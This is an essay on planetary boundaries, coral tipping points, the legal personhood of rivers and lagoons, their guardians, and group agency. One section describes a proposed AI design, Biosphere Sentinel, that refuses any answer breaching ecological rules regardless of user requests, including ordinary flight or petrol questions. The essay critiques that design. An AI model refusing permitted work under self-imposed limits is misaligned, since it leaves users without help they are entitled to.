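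Montoya and colleagues also think the planetary boundaries framework does harm. If damage is considered safe up to some limit, people may conclude that they can keep depleting nature until they reach it. Advice to thin European forests and plant hardy tree species, meant to keep timber production away from a tipping point, endangered old trees and the species that depend on them. Montoya and colleagues prefer targets that people can check, such as protecting 17 per cent of the land, and measures such as how quickly an ecosystem recovers.

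A 2015 revision of the framework had already answered part of this by stating that not every process in the framework has a single threshold on a global or continental scale. Montoya and colleagues quote this statement and regard it as a surrender, because a limit that marks no particular change could lie anywhere. The latest assessment takes a similar position to the revision, treating an exceeded limit as a sign of growing risk, not of immediate catastrophe, according to NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* (2026).

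A planetary boundary can be useful even if it does not mark a natural threshold. Doctors treat blood pressure above a chosen figure because the risk rises with the pressure, even though nothing sudden happens at that figure. But the position of such a limit depends partly on how much risk people will accept, which scientists cannot decide for them. Unclear definitions are a weaker objection for carbon dioxide, which has a clear unit and a long record of measurements, than for extinctions or the share of plant growth that people take.

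### Coral reefs and a claimed threshold

Warm-water coral reefs are one of the more plausible cases of a tipping point. Rogers reports that in 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues placed them among five parts of the Earth system that could tip within 1.5 °C of warming. The others include the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Climate Change Tracker estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.38 °C in 2025. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, heat strong enough to cause bleaching affected about 84.4 per cent of the world's reef area between January 2023 and September 2025, in the largest such event on record.

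The 84.4 per cent refers to reefs under heat stress, not reefs that died. Bleached corals can regain their algae if the water cools soon enough. Even widespread death would not by itself show that reefs share one threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 reefs, and each collapses at its own level of warming. If those levels are spread evenly between 1 °C and 2 °C, each further tenth of a degree destroys 100 reefs, so the loss is gradual. If 800 of the reefs collapse between 1.4 °C and 1.5 °C, that tenth of a degree destroys all 800. Each reef has a local tipping point in both cases, but only the second case has anything like a tipping point for reefs in general.

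Reefs supply one another with larvae, so when one dies, its neighbours recover more slowly from the next hot summer. This could turn scattered losses into a self-sustaining decline. Montoya and colleagues accept that models of local communities can show thresholds, so their objection applies mainly to the step from local to global collapse.

People can limit warming without deciding where a reef ends or which animals belong to it. But that limit would not stop a ship from dragging its anchor through the coral.

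### Limits written into AI systems

Some researchers treat AI mainly as a tool for studying nature. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Enhancing nature's contributions to people* describes how AI can identify animals from recordings and predict which wetlands are under threat. Garry Rogers, who works with a conservation group in Arizona, wants instead to bind AI systems to ecological limits. His May 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, sets out a design called Biosphere Sentinel.

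Developers commonly train language models on human judgments of which answer is better. Rogers objects that people who judge answers one at a time cannot tell what would happen if millions of users received similar advice. He also claims that the usual training methods contain no firm rule to protect the biosphere. Biosphere Sentinel would add one as follows:

1. The language model drafts an answer.
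2. A translation step picks out the actions that the draft recommends and rewrites them as formal statements.
3. A separate program, the logic solver Z3, checks those statements against rules based on the planetary boundaries.
4. If the solver finds a violation, the system refuses, whatever the user has asked for.

The rules would forbid answers that cross a limit, push an already exceeded limit further, or raise the risk of irreversible change. Training would favour permitted answers that score well on a weighted sum of eight goals, with the largest weights on biodiversity and cleaning up pollution.

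The difficulty with small emitters returns at the third step. Suppose a user asks for help planning a holiday flight that will emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. The first rule permits the flight because the world exceeded the climate limit long ago, so the flight cannot cross it. But the second rule forbids it for pushing the concentration further past the limit, and also forbids most requests that involve petrol, cement or beef. Rogers accepts that the system might refuse too much and leaves the matter to testing and later amendment.

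An exemption for small effects would not solve the problem. If the system ignored anything under ten tonnes, 100 million answers that led to nine tonnes each would still add 900 million tonnes. A developer could keep a running total across all answers, but would then need a rule for assigning each tonne to the traveller, the airline or the developer, and for deciding whether to count it at all if the traveller would have flown without help. Someone would have to write that rule, because a solver can apply it exactly but cannot choose it.

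The design is more convincing for large decisions. Draining a peatland or exhausting an aquifer is the work of a few identifiable people in one place, and Rogers gives both as examples of actions a system should refuse to recommend. Even then, the system would need a reliable forecast of the damage. The Stockholm Resilience Centre notes that only about half of the models that predict nature's benefits to people include an estimate of uncertainty.

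Rogers ranks the biosphere's integrity above human survival needs, arguing that nobody can survive without a working biosphere. That is a good reason to put avoiding total collapse first, but not to refuse advice on fertilizer during a famine just because the world has already exceeded its nitrogen limit. The limits were meant to serve people, and Rockström (2025) still describes the safe operating space as one in which human equity, prosperity and health are possible.

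Rogers does not claim to have shown that the whole design works in practice. He also acknowledges that refusal rules only indirectly affect the pressure that AI itself creates through its buildings and power supply. He cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. A rule of shares would be easier to apply to data centres than to holiday flights, because a data centre has an owner, an address and an electricity meter.

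## How laws define a river, forest or lagoon

Since 2014, legislatures and courts in several countries have made particular rivers, forests, mountains and a lagoon legal persons, which means the law treats them as holders of rights or duties. Companies have long had this status, and the explanatory note to New Zealand Parliament's *Te Urewera–Tūhoe Bill* (2013) cites them as the model. Unlike a company, which begins with its registration, a river exists before anyone gives it rights, so lawmakers have to decide whether its tributaries, the groundwater beneath it and the farms on its slopes belong to it.

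### A forest, a river and a mountain in New Zealand

Te Urewera is a region of forested hills in New Zealand's North Island and the homeland of the Tūhoe people. It was a national park on Crown land until the *Te Urewera Act 2014* made it a legal entity and transferred the land to it. A schedule to the Act gives the area to the square metre, as "208671.3397 hectares, more or less", in 63 numbered sections on a survey plan.

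Te Urewera's legal boundary follows property titles rather than the extent of the forest. Parliament left out 62 hectares of a mountain called Tāwhiuau and vested them in the name of an ancestor of another tribe, Ngāti Manawa, although Te Urewera's board manages them as if they were part of Te Urewera. The bed of Lake Waikaremoana also has separate owners. According to the commentary on New Zealand Parliament's *Te Urewera–Tūhoe Bill* (2014), a Tūhoe trust board held 72 per cent of the shares in it, which would pass to a new charitable trust. Under the Act, those who manage the forest must also preserve its native species as far as possible and exterminate introduced ones, so the law treats possums as harmful even though they live inside the boundary.

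New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the Whanganui River a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. The Act describes Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole" that runs from the mountains to the sea and includes all the river's physical and metaphysical elements, but it uses narrower definitions for practical purposes.

The river consists of the main channel, all natural tributaries (even those that sometimes run dry), the lakes and wetlands connected to them, and the beds of all these. The bed is the land that the water covers at its fullest flow without overtopping the banks. It includes the subsoil, the plants attached to it and the air above the water. The river therefore excludes the flood plain, and the definition does not mention groundwater. The surrounding catchment, which has its own survey plan, is not part of the river, but officials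 must take the river's status into account when they decide on activities there that affect the river.

Te Awa Tupua received only the parts of the riverbed that belonged to the Crown, excluding lake beds, roads, railway lines and structures. Parliament gave it no ownership of the water or the fish, and left existing private rights and water permits in force. Nobody needs the consent of the river's representatives to take, dam or divert its water. Although the law defines the river as indivisible, a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from its headwaters into another catchment.

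The contrast makes more sense if the description of a living whole records how the Whanganui tribes understand the river, while the narrower definitions settle who owns what. The 2017 Act includes the tribes' saying "I am the River and the River is me" and describes Te Awa Tupua as a single entity made up of many elements and communities. Under that description, the people of the river may be part of Te Awa Tupua, though the technical definition leaves them out. The Act settled only the tribes' historical claims that concern the river. A 2026 bill, the New Zealand Parliament's *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill*, deals with further claims and includes a clause on how it relates to the 2017 Act.

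The most recent of these New Zealand statutes, the *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025*, has the least exact definition. It recognizes a volcano and its neighbouring mountains as a legal person, Te Kāhui Tupua, "from their peaks to, and including, all the surrounding lands". It then defines the surrounding lands as those in the Taranaki region that form part of Te Kāhui Tupua. This is circular, because a reader must already know which lands belong to Te Kāhui Tupua to apply the definition.

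The circularity does little harm because not much depends on it. A schedule separately describes the national park land that the mountains now own, and private property rights continue. Officials acting under other laws in the surrounding lands may consider the mountains' status but do not have to.

The forest on Taranaki has a very clear edge for a legal reason. In the 1880s a government commission excluded all land within six miles of the peak from the areas it proposed to return to Māori. The Crown made that land a forest reserve and later a national park, and farmers cleared the forest outside it. Satellite images now show an almost perfect green disc surrounded by pasture. Any botanist would find the edge in the same place, although officials first drew it with a compass.

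### Whole basins in Spain and Colombia

The Mar Menor is a saltwater lagoon on Spain's south-eastern coast, where fertilizer from irrigated fields has fed blooms of algae. After thousands of dead fish washed ashore in October 2019, more than 55,000 people demonstrated in Cartagena, according to the law firm ECIJA's briefing *Nota informativa nueva ley para la proteccion del mar menor*. *Ley 19/2022, de 30 de septiembre* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2022) made the lagoon a legal person. Its preamble gives two reasons: the crisis itself and the failure of twenty-five years of regulation to prevent it.

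The Spanish parliament gave this status to the lagoon together with its basin. The law describes the basin as a sloping plain of 1,600 square kilometres between ranges of hills, which is about twelve times the area of the lagoon. It includes the soil, the communities of organisms, the aquifers that can affect the lagoon, and the channels that drain the plain, which are dry for most of the year. The people of the basin mainly have duties under the law. Landowners keep their land, but the lagoon's right to protection requires authorities to limit or refuse activities that endanger the ecosystem. This restriction is much stronger than any in the New Zealand Acts.

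Fifty-two deputies from the right-wing party Vox challenged the whole law, arguing in part that it left people unsure of their legal position. Spain's constitutional court upheld it, with a dissent, in *Sentencia 142/2024, de 20 de noviembre de 2024* (2024). A study, *La constitucionalidad del mar menor como persona jurídica* (2025), objects that the majority never determined what kind of legal person the lagoon is. It adds that the Council of State, which advises the government, had warned against issuing regulations until this was settled.

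The government issued them anyway in February 2025, in BOE's *Reial decret 90/2025, d'11 de febrer* (2025), which sets up the bodies that act for the lagoon. The decree's title covers the lagoon and its basin, but its preamble calls the rights-holder the "lagoon ecosystem". This leaves some doubt about whether a dry hillside in the basin is part of the rights-holder or only part of its surroundings. Plaza Martín (2025), in *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor*, compares the lagoon's crisis to the Hydra of Greek myth because the crisis returns after every attempt to end it.

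In *Sentencia T-622 de 2016* (2016), Colombia's constitutional court recognized the Atrato River, its basin and its tributaries as a single entity with rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration. Illegal miners had polluted the river with mercury, and the court held that this also violated the rights to water and food of the Black and Indigenous communities living along it. The court treated these communities' way of life and the river's health as inseparable. The recognition mentions neither groundwater nor particular species.

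The court gave several ministries and local governments a year to plan the clean-up of the basin, according to a compliance order from the Colombian judiciary (Rama Judicial) that quotes the ruling. *Los ríos como sujetos de derechos* (Gutiérrez Pisso, Caldón Palechor and colleagues, 2024) analyses later decisions in which Colombian judges recognized seven more watercourses as subjects of rights.

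### A farm upstream

Suppose that a farmer keeps cattle some miles upstream of a protected river or lagoon. A small stream crosses his pasture and carries fertilizer down to it. Whether his farm is inside the entity, outside it or a source of harm to it depends on the law:

| | Whanganui | Te Urewera | Taranaki | Mar Menor | Atrato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main extent | Watercourses and their beds | Surveyed land | Mountains and "surrounding lands" | Lagoon and basin | River, tributaries and basin |
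| Groundwater | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Included | Not listed |
| Plants and animals | Plants attached to the bed | Native species protected | Only as "physical elements" | Included | Not listed |
| People | Tribes have a lasting connection | Tūhoe have a lasting connection | Tribes trace their descent from it | Residents owe it duties | Communities have linked rights |
| Existing private rights | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue, within limits | Orders target illegal mining |
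| The farm | Outside, except for the streambed | Outside | Unclear | Inside | Inside |

In the Whanganui catchment, a streambed that crosses a farm is part of the river, although the farmer may still own it. He can transfer it to Te Awa Tupua, the river as a legal person, if he and the river's representatives agree. His pasture is outside the river but may harm it. If he applies for a permit that would increase pollution, officials must consider the river's legal status, but his existing permits remain valid.

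A neighbour's land is outside Te Urewera, and the Act protects his title to it. The board could still make him an offer for the land if he poses a risk, because one consideration in adding land is whether it would shield Te Urewera from activities outside its borders.

A farm in the Mar Menor basin is part of the legal person whose rights it may be violating. Its fertilizer flows from one part of that person to another without crossing the outer boundary, so an AI system that enforced only a rule against crossing the boundary would allow it. The Spanish law avoids this problem by prohibiting damage to the ecosystem, whether it comes from inside or outside.

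Including the basin makes some claims easier. People can object to the destruction of a wetland several kilometres inland without first proving that it affected the lagoon. Under the New Zealand Act, they would have to show an effect on the river if the wetland had no connection to it. But if the broad definition makes the soil of a lettuce field part of an ecosystem with a right to evolve naturally, every ploughing seems to infringe that right. Nobody applies the law that way, which suggests that cases depend less on the ecosystem's boundaries than on some further idea of what counts as harm.

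Under the Atrato judgment, a farm's status depends on what kind of farm it is. Any farm in the basin is inside the entity, and the court ordered the state to help communities recover their traditional ways of growing and catching food. A small plot of plantains would therefore be something to restore, whereas a large plantation that leaked pesticide would be a plausible source of harm, although the judgment was mainly about mining, not plantations.

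### The Ganges and Lake Erie

In March 2017 the high court of Uttarakhand, a state in northern India, declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers to be legal persons, along with all their tributaries and every natural stream that flows into them "continuously or intermittently". The same phrase appears in New Zealand's definition of the Whanganui. The Whanganui lies within one country and one mapped catchment, but the Ganges leaves Uttarakhand early in its course, crosses several other Indian states and continues into Bangladesh.

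The government of Uttarakhand appealed. It argued that it could not take responsibility for rivers beyond its borders and asked whether flood victims could sue the officials whom the court had named as the rivers' guardians. India's Supreme Court stayed the ruling in July 2017. The problem was that the Ganges, though its course was known, extended beyond the jurisdiction of the authority the court had put in charge of it.

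The same mismatch affected the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which voters in Toledo, Ohio, added to the city charter in February 2019. In 2014, toxins from algae had made the city's tap water unsafe to drink for about three days. The amendment gave the lake and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". Drewes Farms, a family business that fertilized its fields in the watershed, sued the city the day after the vote.

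Judge Jack Zouhary struck the amendment down in February 2020, mainly because it was vague about what conduct it prohibited. A farmer who read it could not tell how much fertilizer, if any, would infringe the lake's right to flourish. People nevertheless often cite the case as proof that an ecosystem is too vague to have rights. Zouhary contrasted the amendment with an ordinance in Madison, Wisconsin, that restricted fertilizers containing phosphorus and had survived a similar lawsuit. He considered the lake's size in a separate argument about the city's powers, writing that Lake Erie "is not a pond in Toledo", since it borders four states and two countries.

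The Mar Menor law supports this reading of the case. Its list of what the ecosystem includes (the natural features of the water, communities of organisms, soil, and ecosystems on land and in water) is nearly the same as Toledo's. The Spanish parliament, however, has authority over the whole basin, and Spain's constitutional court did not find the law too uncertain. The comparison is imperfect because the courts applied different constitutions, but the description of the ecosystem was evidently not enough to invalidate the Spanish law.

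### A forest that stopped a mine

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature as a whole, which it describes as the place where life reproduces and occurs. These rights include the maintenance of nature's cycles and evolutionary processes. People could therefore defend the Los Cedros cloud forest in court without a legislature first declaring it a legal person. The forest is a reserve of about 6,400 hectares in the north-west, with endangered monkeys, spectacled bears and many plants that grow almost nowhere else. The government had granted mining concessions over roughly two thirds of it to the state mining company, ENAMI.

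In November 2021 the country's constitutional court ruled that the mining permits violated the rights of nature, as well as people's rights to water and to consultation. The constitution requires the state to restrict activities that could drive species extinct, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles. The court held that the state must act when such damage is possible, without waiting for scientific proof. It cancelled the permits and banned mining throughout the reserve.

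Los Cedros had advantages that Lake Erie lacked. The rights came from a national constitution, the reserve already had an official boundary, and the court had to assess one company's plans inside that boundary instead of the combined effects of thousands of farms. The court did not need to decide where the forest's ecological community ended. If the mine had been just outside the reserve and had polluted a stream flowing into it, the case would have depended much more on evidence of harm.

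### Natural and usable boundaries

Drainage basins do fairly well on the test of extent. Rain that falls on opposite sides of a ridge flows to different rivers, and two surveyors who map the ridge independently should largely agree on where it runs. The legal boundaries of the Atrato and the Mar Menor have a geographic basis that Te Urewera's mostly lack.

But groundwater does not always follow the ridges. Rain on a hillside may run east over the surface to a river, while the water that soaks in moves west towards a lagoon. The hillside is then outside the lagoon's surface basin but above an aquifer that feeds it. Spanish legislators had a reason to include the aquifers, since groundwater can carry fertilizer into the lagoon. Someone concerned with the movements of fish would draw a different boundary that included part of the Mediterranean.

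The laws also differ on whether a basin is part of its river. Lawmakers in New Zealand placed the Whanganui's hillsides outside the river, while judges in Colombia placed the Atrato's inside. Both decisions are consistent with how water flows. The lawmakers and judges chose different units for different purposes, so a ridge is not the river's natural edge just because it is easy to find.

A court may need only a usable boundary, and how exact it must be depends on what the law does with it. New Zealand can leave the lands around Taranaki vague because officials there may consider the mountains' status but don't have to. Land registries and laws that punish people need more precise boundaries. But an exact boundary cannot make up for a law that is vague about what people may do. Even if Toledo had surveyed the watershed to the nearest metre, farmers would still have been unsure how much fertilizer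 they could use.

Laws can also keep a boundary usable as the entity moves. If the Whanganui changes course naturally and floods Crown reserve land, that land passes to Te Awa Tupua once it becomes part of the riverbed, and land the river abandons can return to the Crown. Surveyors can reapply the definition of the bed wherever the water goes. Te Urewera's surveyed sections, by contrast, are fixed. If a warmer climate shifted the forest beyond them, its new ground would belong to someone else until the board acquired it and the government formally added it.

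## Standing and guardians for natural entities

Even after a law defines a river's limits, someone has to act when a factory pollutes it. Courts hear only parties with standing, the right to bring a claim, so laws that make rivers legal persons usually name guardians to act for them. These guardians are relevant to the fourth test, whether someone can consent or object on an entity's behalf.

### What it takes to hold a right

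The American law professor Christopher Stone made the best-known case for such guardians. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) he proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans, rivers and the natural environment as a whole. He did not mean that nobody could cut down a tree, since people have rights too and some states still execute them. On his definition, a thing holds legal rights only if some public authority will review actions that conflict with them, and if

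- it can bring legal actions itself,
- courts must take injury to it into account, and
- any remedy goes to its benefit.

Under the common law, the rules that English and American judges built up case by case, a stream met none of these conditions. Suppose a mill's pollution costs 100 landowners downstream $100 a year each. Together they lose $10,000, but no single owner has much reason to sue. If some do, the court weighs their losses against the mill's and ignores the harm to the fish. Any damages go to the owners, who don't have to spend them on the stream. If those who sue have lost $3,000 and cleaner equipment would cost the mill $5,000, the mill will pay them and keep polluting, even if the damage to the stream itself is $10,000.

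Stone answered the objection that streams cannot speak by noting that companies, states, universities and infants can't either, and that lawyers speak for them. Courts appoint guardians for old people who can no longer manage their affairs, and Stone wanted them to do the same for natural objects. An environmental group could ask to become the guardian of a threatened valley. It could then inspect the land, monitor pollution, appear at hearings and sue in the valley's name. Damages would go into a trust fund that would pay for repairs and the guardian's fees. A court could replace a guardian who had a conflict of interest. A judgment against the valley would bind it, so another group could not simply bring the same case again.

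The comparison with companies and infants shows that a rights-holder need not speak, but it is less helpful on what a guardian should say. An infant can be hungry or in pain, and a company has directors who vote on its decisions. A river has neither feelings nor a way of making decisions, so its guardian needs instructions from another source.

### The Mineral King case

Stone wrote while a suitable case was before the US Supreme Court. The Forest Service had approved a $35 million ski resort by Walt Disney Enterprises in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The resort would take 14,000 visitors a day, and the road to it would cross Sequoia National Park. The Sierra Club, a conservation organization, sued the federal officials responsible. The club relied on its long record of concern for such places and did not claim that its members used the valley.

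The court rejected the suit in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), by four votes to three according to the Federalist Society. Justice Potter Stewart accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife can count as an injury, even when many people share it, but he required whoever sues to be among the injured. If an interest in the problem were enough, he reasoned, courts would have no basis for turning away any other group or citizen with the same sincere interest.

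Justice William O. Douglas dissented, writing that the case should have been called *Mineral King v. Morton*. Ships and companies already appear in court as parties, and he saw no reason why valleys and rivers could not. People with a meaningful relation to a river, such as a fisherman, a canoeist, a zoologist or a logger, would speak for it. But the logger and the canoeist may want opposite things for the river, and the list gives no way to choose between them.

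In *The Trees Are Still Standing*, McKeown describes the dissent as a rallying cry for opening the courts to the protection of nature, but federal courts followed the majority. The Sierra Club easily satisfied the majority's rule by amending its complaint to say that its members visited Mineral King, and the suit continued. Disney never built the resort, and in 1978 Congress added the valley to the national park. The rule would be much harder to satisfy for a patch of deep seabed that nobody visits.

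### Guardians in office

Te Pou Tupua, the office that acts for the Whanganui River, consists of two people. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other, but the two sides appoint both jointly. According to Waatea News' *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017), the first two were Tariana Turia, a former member of parliament, and Turama Hawira, an educator, each appointed for three years. RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River* reports that Keria Ponga, who had worked in community development for decades, later replaced Turia.

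In the 2017 Act, the New Zealand Parliament appointed the office to speak for the river and act as landowner for most of the riverbed that the Crown handed over. The office cannot veto water use, but work on the bed may require its consent. It cannot sell or mortgage the former Crown riverbed. A separate strategy group of up to 17 members writes a plan for the river's health, which officials must take into account. Tribes, councils, conservationists, the tourism industry and the power company Genesis Energy have seats in the group.

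Waatea News puts the river's fund at $30 million. Applicants compete for grants from the Crown's contribution. Te Pou Tupua may spend the fund's income and outside donations on its own costs.

Morris and Peng, who study how institutions have represented non-human interests, consider this a durable arrangement. Their example is the consent that Whanganui's port received for dredging in 2025. The work went ahead, but the process had to address the river's legal status. This is evidence that the Act changed the procedure, but not that the river is cleaner or richer in fish than it would have been without a guardian.

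Spain's law divides responsibility for the Mar Menor lagoon among three bodies. A committee of representatives has thirteen members, three from the national government, three from the regional government and seven from the public. A monitoring commission has members from the surrounding towns and from farming, fishing, business and environmental groups. A scientific committee advises on the lagoon's condition. Anyone may also sue in the lagoon's name and recover their costs if they win. The detailed rules date only from 2025, so the three bodies have had little time to improve the lagoon after decades of deterioration.

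Colombia's constitutional court ordered the government and the river communities to name one guardian each for the Atrato River. The president chose the environment ministry, and the communities chose a group of seven women and seven men from their own organizations. Illegal mining has continued along the river. The community guardians have a formal role in planning the clean-up, but they cannot arrest miners or remove dredges, so they still depend on the state agencies whose failure led to the case.

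Ecuador's constitution lets any person or community bring a claim for nature, so the country does not rely on a permanent guardian. Morris and Peng report at least twelve such cases between 2008 and 2016, nine of which succeeded. A forest's defence therefore does not depend on one guardian's willingness to sue. But two groups may make contradictory claims in court about the same forest, and neither has to look after it once the case is over.

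### Knowing what a river needs

Stone thought critics exaggerated how hard it is to know what a natural object needs. He could tell from dry blades and bald patches that his lawn needed water, and he said he was surer of this than an attorney general can be about whether "the United States" wants to appeal a case.

The lawn is a convenient example because a gardener maintains it. Without water and mowing, weeds and shrubs would replace it, and they might grow perfectly well. The yellow blades show what the grass needs, but the gardener is the one who wants a lawn there. A guardian of a lake that could be either clear or green has the same difficulty in deciding which state is better for the lake, as ecologists know from their disputes about ecosystem health. Stone conceded in a footnote that the larger the entity, the less certain anyone can be about what it wants. A stand of pines plainly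 does better without smog, but he was less sure that the mountain cares about the pines.

Te Pou Tupua must act in the river's interests and consistently with four values in the Act: the physical and spiritual sustenance the river gives, its unity, the tribes' bond with it and responsibility for it, and the common purpose of keeping it healthy. A guardian could oppose a new dam in the headwaters because it would divide the river, without guessing at the river's wishes. The values give less guidance on a jetty that would bring jobs but destroy a place where eels live. The Act defines health and well-being to include social, cultural and economic health as well as environmental health, so both supporters and opponents could appeal to that definition.

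The question of what the river wants is less important in Māori accounts, because they begin with the relationship between the people and the river. The preamble to New Zealand's *Waikato-Tainui Raupatu Claims (Waikato River) Settlement Act 2010* opens with a saying of the Waikato-Tainui people that the river belongs to them and they to the river, and that nobody can separate the two. The Whanganui tribes similarly say that they are the river. On this view, a guardian's main task is to see that people meet their obligations to the river. People can likewise tend an ancestor's grave out of obligation, without first finding out what the ancestor would want.

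This is a good answer for people who have that relationship. A dairy farmer whose grandparents came from Scotland may not have it, though councils and the farming industry's seat on the strategy group give him some say. The answer is also hard to apply to a remote reef with which no community has such a history.

### Loyalty and liability

Guardians might favor the interests of whoever appoints them. Morris and Peng point out that the officials the Uttarakhand court named as guardians of the Ganges and Yamuna belonged to the administration that had overseen ineffective pollution control for decades. Stone had warned against relying on government departments, which have to satisfy many interests at once. He wanted outside guardians, supervised by the attorney general because no human beneficiary would be watching them closely. But outside guardians have loyalties too, and a hiking club, for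 example, might care more about the trails than about the wolves.

In New Zealand, joint appointment makes it harder for either side to install a loyalist, and the Auditor-General audits the office. But the Whanganui tribes' trust provides its administrative support, and Scoop's *Appointment Of New Te Pou Tupua Welcomed* lists the trust among the organizations in which Ponga had held leadership roles. Under Stone's model, a court would want to monitor such a tie, but on the Māori account, a close connection with the river's people helps qualify someone to speak for the river.

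Another objection is that if a river can sue, people may be able to sue the river. Stone accepted this and suggested that flood victims could claim against the river's trust fund, though he wondered whether the river, the mountains or the snow would be responsible. One bad flood could then use up the money meant for repairs. Morris and Peng list liability among the reasons the Indian Supreme Court stayed the Ganges ruling.

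The New Zealand Parliament settled most of this in advance. The 2017 Act protects the two office-holders from personal liability if they act in good faith. On terms in a schedule, it also excludes liabilities that the river would otherwise have as owner of the former Crown riverbed, and it leaves the Crown with certain liabilities of its own. Careful drafting can therefore deal with the objection, but it makes the river an unusual legal person that has an owner's rights but few of the usual liabilities.

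### Consent to a change

A patient's consent permits surgery that would otherwise be an assault, but it is harder to say what could play that role when people propose to alter a river for its own good. In 2023 and 2024, crews removed four dams from the Klamath River in Oregon and California. The lakes behind the dams drained, and their mud killed fish in the first months. In autumn 2024, salmon swam past the dam sites for the first time in about a century. A guardian for the river would have had to decide whether the lakes were part of it or damage to it.

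When patients cannot decide for themselves, doctors ask what they would have chosen or what would be best for them. A river has never chosen anything, so only the second question makes sense, and the answer depends on which condition of the river people take as the standard. Removing a dam looks like healing if the standard is the undammed river. The river also cannot confirm or reject its guardian's decision afterwards, as a patient can by complaining about a surgeon's mistake.

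The choice of guardian matters too. Stone imagined a tributary with one guardian and the whole river system with another. If the first approved a project and the second refused, somebody would have to decide which guardian took priority. He suggested sending such disputes to the court responsible for the largest entity under acute threat.

The interests of individual animals may also conflict with those of an ecosystem. Sebo, in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* (2025), argues that insects should be legal persons as individuals because there is a realistic possibility that they are sentient. If the law adopted both his proposal and Stone's, a forest's guardian might approve a controlled fire that a lawyer for the ants would oppose.

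In New Zealand, if someone agrees in writing to a project, the authority that grants the permit normally disregards the project's effects on that person. But under the 2017 Act, the authority must still consider every effect on the river even if its guardian, Te Pou Tupua, agrees. The guardian's approval is therefore weaker than a patient's consent, because it does not waive the harm. An AI system that had to respect rivers could likewise treat a guardian's approval as a reason to proceed, while still estimating the damage.

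### AI systems as spokesmen

Some people have proposed giving software part of a guardian's job. In 2016 the Berlin art project terra0 described a forest that would own itself. A program would sell licences to fell some of the trees and use the income to buy the land from the project's founders. The program would act for the forest continuously and could not be bribed, but it would follow a felling rule that its programmers had chosen.

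Morris and Peng propose a different role for AI. They would add feedback from planetary boundary data, climate models, Indigenous knowledge of local ecosystems, records of products' environmental effects, and sensors to the human judgments that developers use to train language models. A system helping plan a factory would then report the likely effects on water and wildlife alongside the costs, and people would decide. They present this as a concept and admit that combining carbon, extinctions and fresh water in one training signal requires value judgments. They also warn that a model might learn the language of ecological concern without the reasoning behind it.

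Such a system would be an adviser rather than a representative. By Morris and Peng's standard, a representative needs a clear mandate, independence from the interests it is meant to restrain, and continuity in office, and training alone provides none of these. People can easily confuse the two roles when the adviser can talk. For example, sensors in a lagoon can show that oxygen is falling. If a chatbot turned the readings into a first-person plea, visitors might think the lagoon itself was speaking, even though a developer had chosen the voice and decided which readings would trigger a plea.

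Someone also has to be responsible for mistakes, such as a false alarm that closes a port for a month. The simplest arrangement would keep a human guardian, who could use an AI system to monitor the water and draft submissions but would be responsible for everything filed, as a lawyer is for a brief that an assistant wrote. Without such a person, the developer, the operator and the public body that installed the system could each blame the others. The choice of supplier would also matter, because a company that cools its data centres with a river's water has an interest in what is said on the river's behalf about water use.

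## Group agents, crowds and publics

A river needs a guardian because it cannot make decisions. The members of a crowd can each decide and speak for themselves, but that doesn't mean the crowd can. A group agent is a group that forms its own judgments and aims and acts on them through some form of organization. Which groups qualify depends on how much organization this requires.

### Three conditions and three judges

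In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit apply the same definition of agency to individuals and groups. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they require an agent to have

- representational states, such as beliefs about how things are,
- motivational states, such as desires about how things should be, and
- the capacity to process both and act on them.

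The third condition requires some consistency, since nobody can act sensibly on the belief that a bridge is both safe and about to collapse. List and Pettit think companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet all three conditions.

A group that decides by majority vote can still reach inconsistent judgments. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages. By law, he owes damages if and only if his contract required an inspection and he skipped it.

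| | The contract required an inspection | He skipped it | He owes damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. If each judge's view of each premise were decided by a coin toss, the contradiction would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of views, or about 9 per cent. For a very large panel, the figure would be close to 25 per cent.

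The court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises, in which case the builder pays although two of the three judges think he owes nothing. Or it can vote only on the conclusion, in which case he pays nothing and the court has no consistent majority reasoning to apply in later cases. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting method can always give consistent answers to every question if it gives all members equal weight and settles each question in the same way, from the votes on that question alone. A group that wants to stay consistent must therefore let its judgments on some questions constrain its judgments on others, and its view may then differ from that of most of its members.

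The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö tried to do without a procedure by suggesting that any set of people has beliefs and desires, which can be represented by listing each member's. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, objects that such a list does not determine what the group will decide. The table above lists everything the judges think about the case, yet the verdict on the builder still depends on which voting procedure they use. Asking the judges which procedure they prefer would not settle the matter, because combining their preferences would require another procedure.

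### Aggregates and organized bodies

The American philosopher Peter French made a similar distinction in the 1980s between conglomerates, which are organized bodies, and aggregates, which are collections of people with no organization through which they could decide anything. Pfeiffer, in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood*, explains that French tells them apart by what happens when their members change. If one person leaves a lynch mob and another joins, it is a different collection, whereas a university stays the same university as its students come and go. French adds that every conglomerate has a decision procedure, enforces stricter standards of conduct than apply outside it, and has roles that give some members power over others. He concludes that a conglomerate can be to blame as a body, while blaming an aggregate is only shorthand for blaming its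 members one by one.

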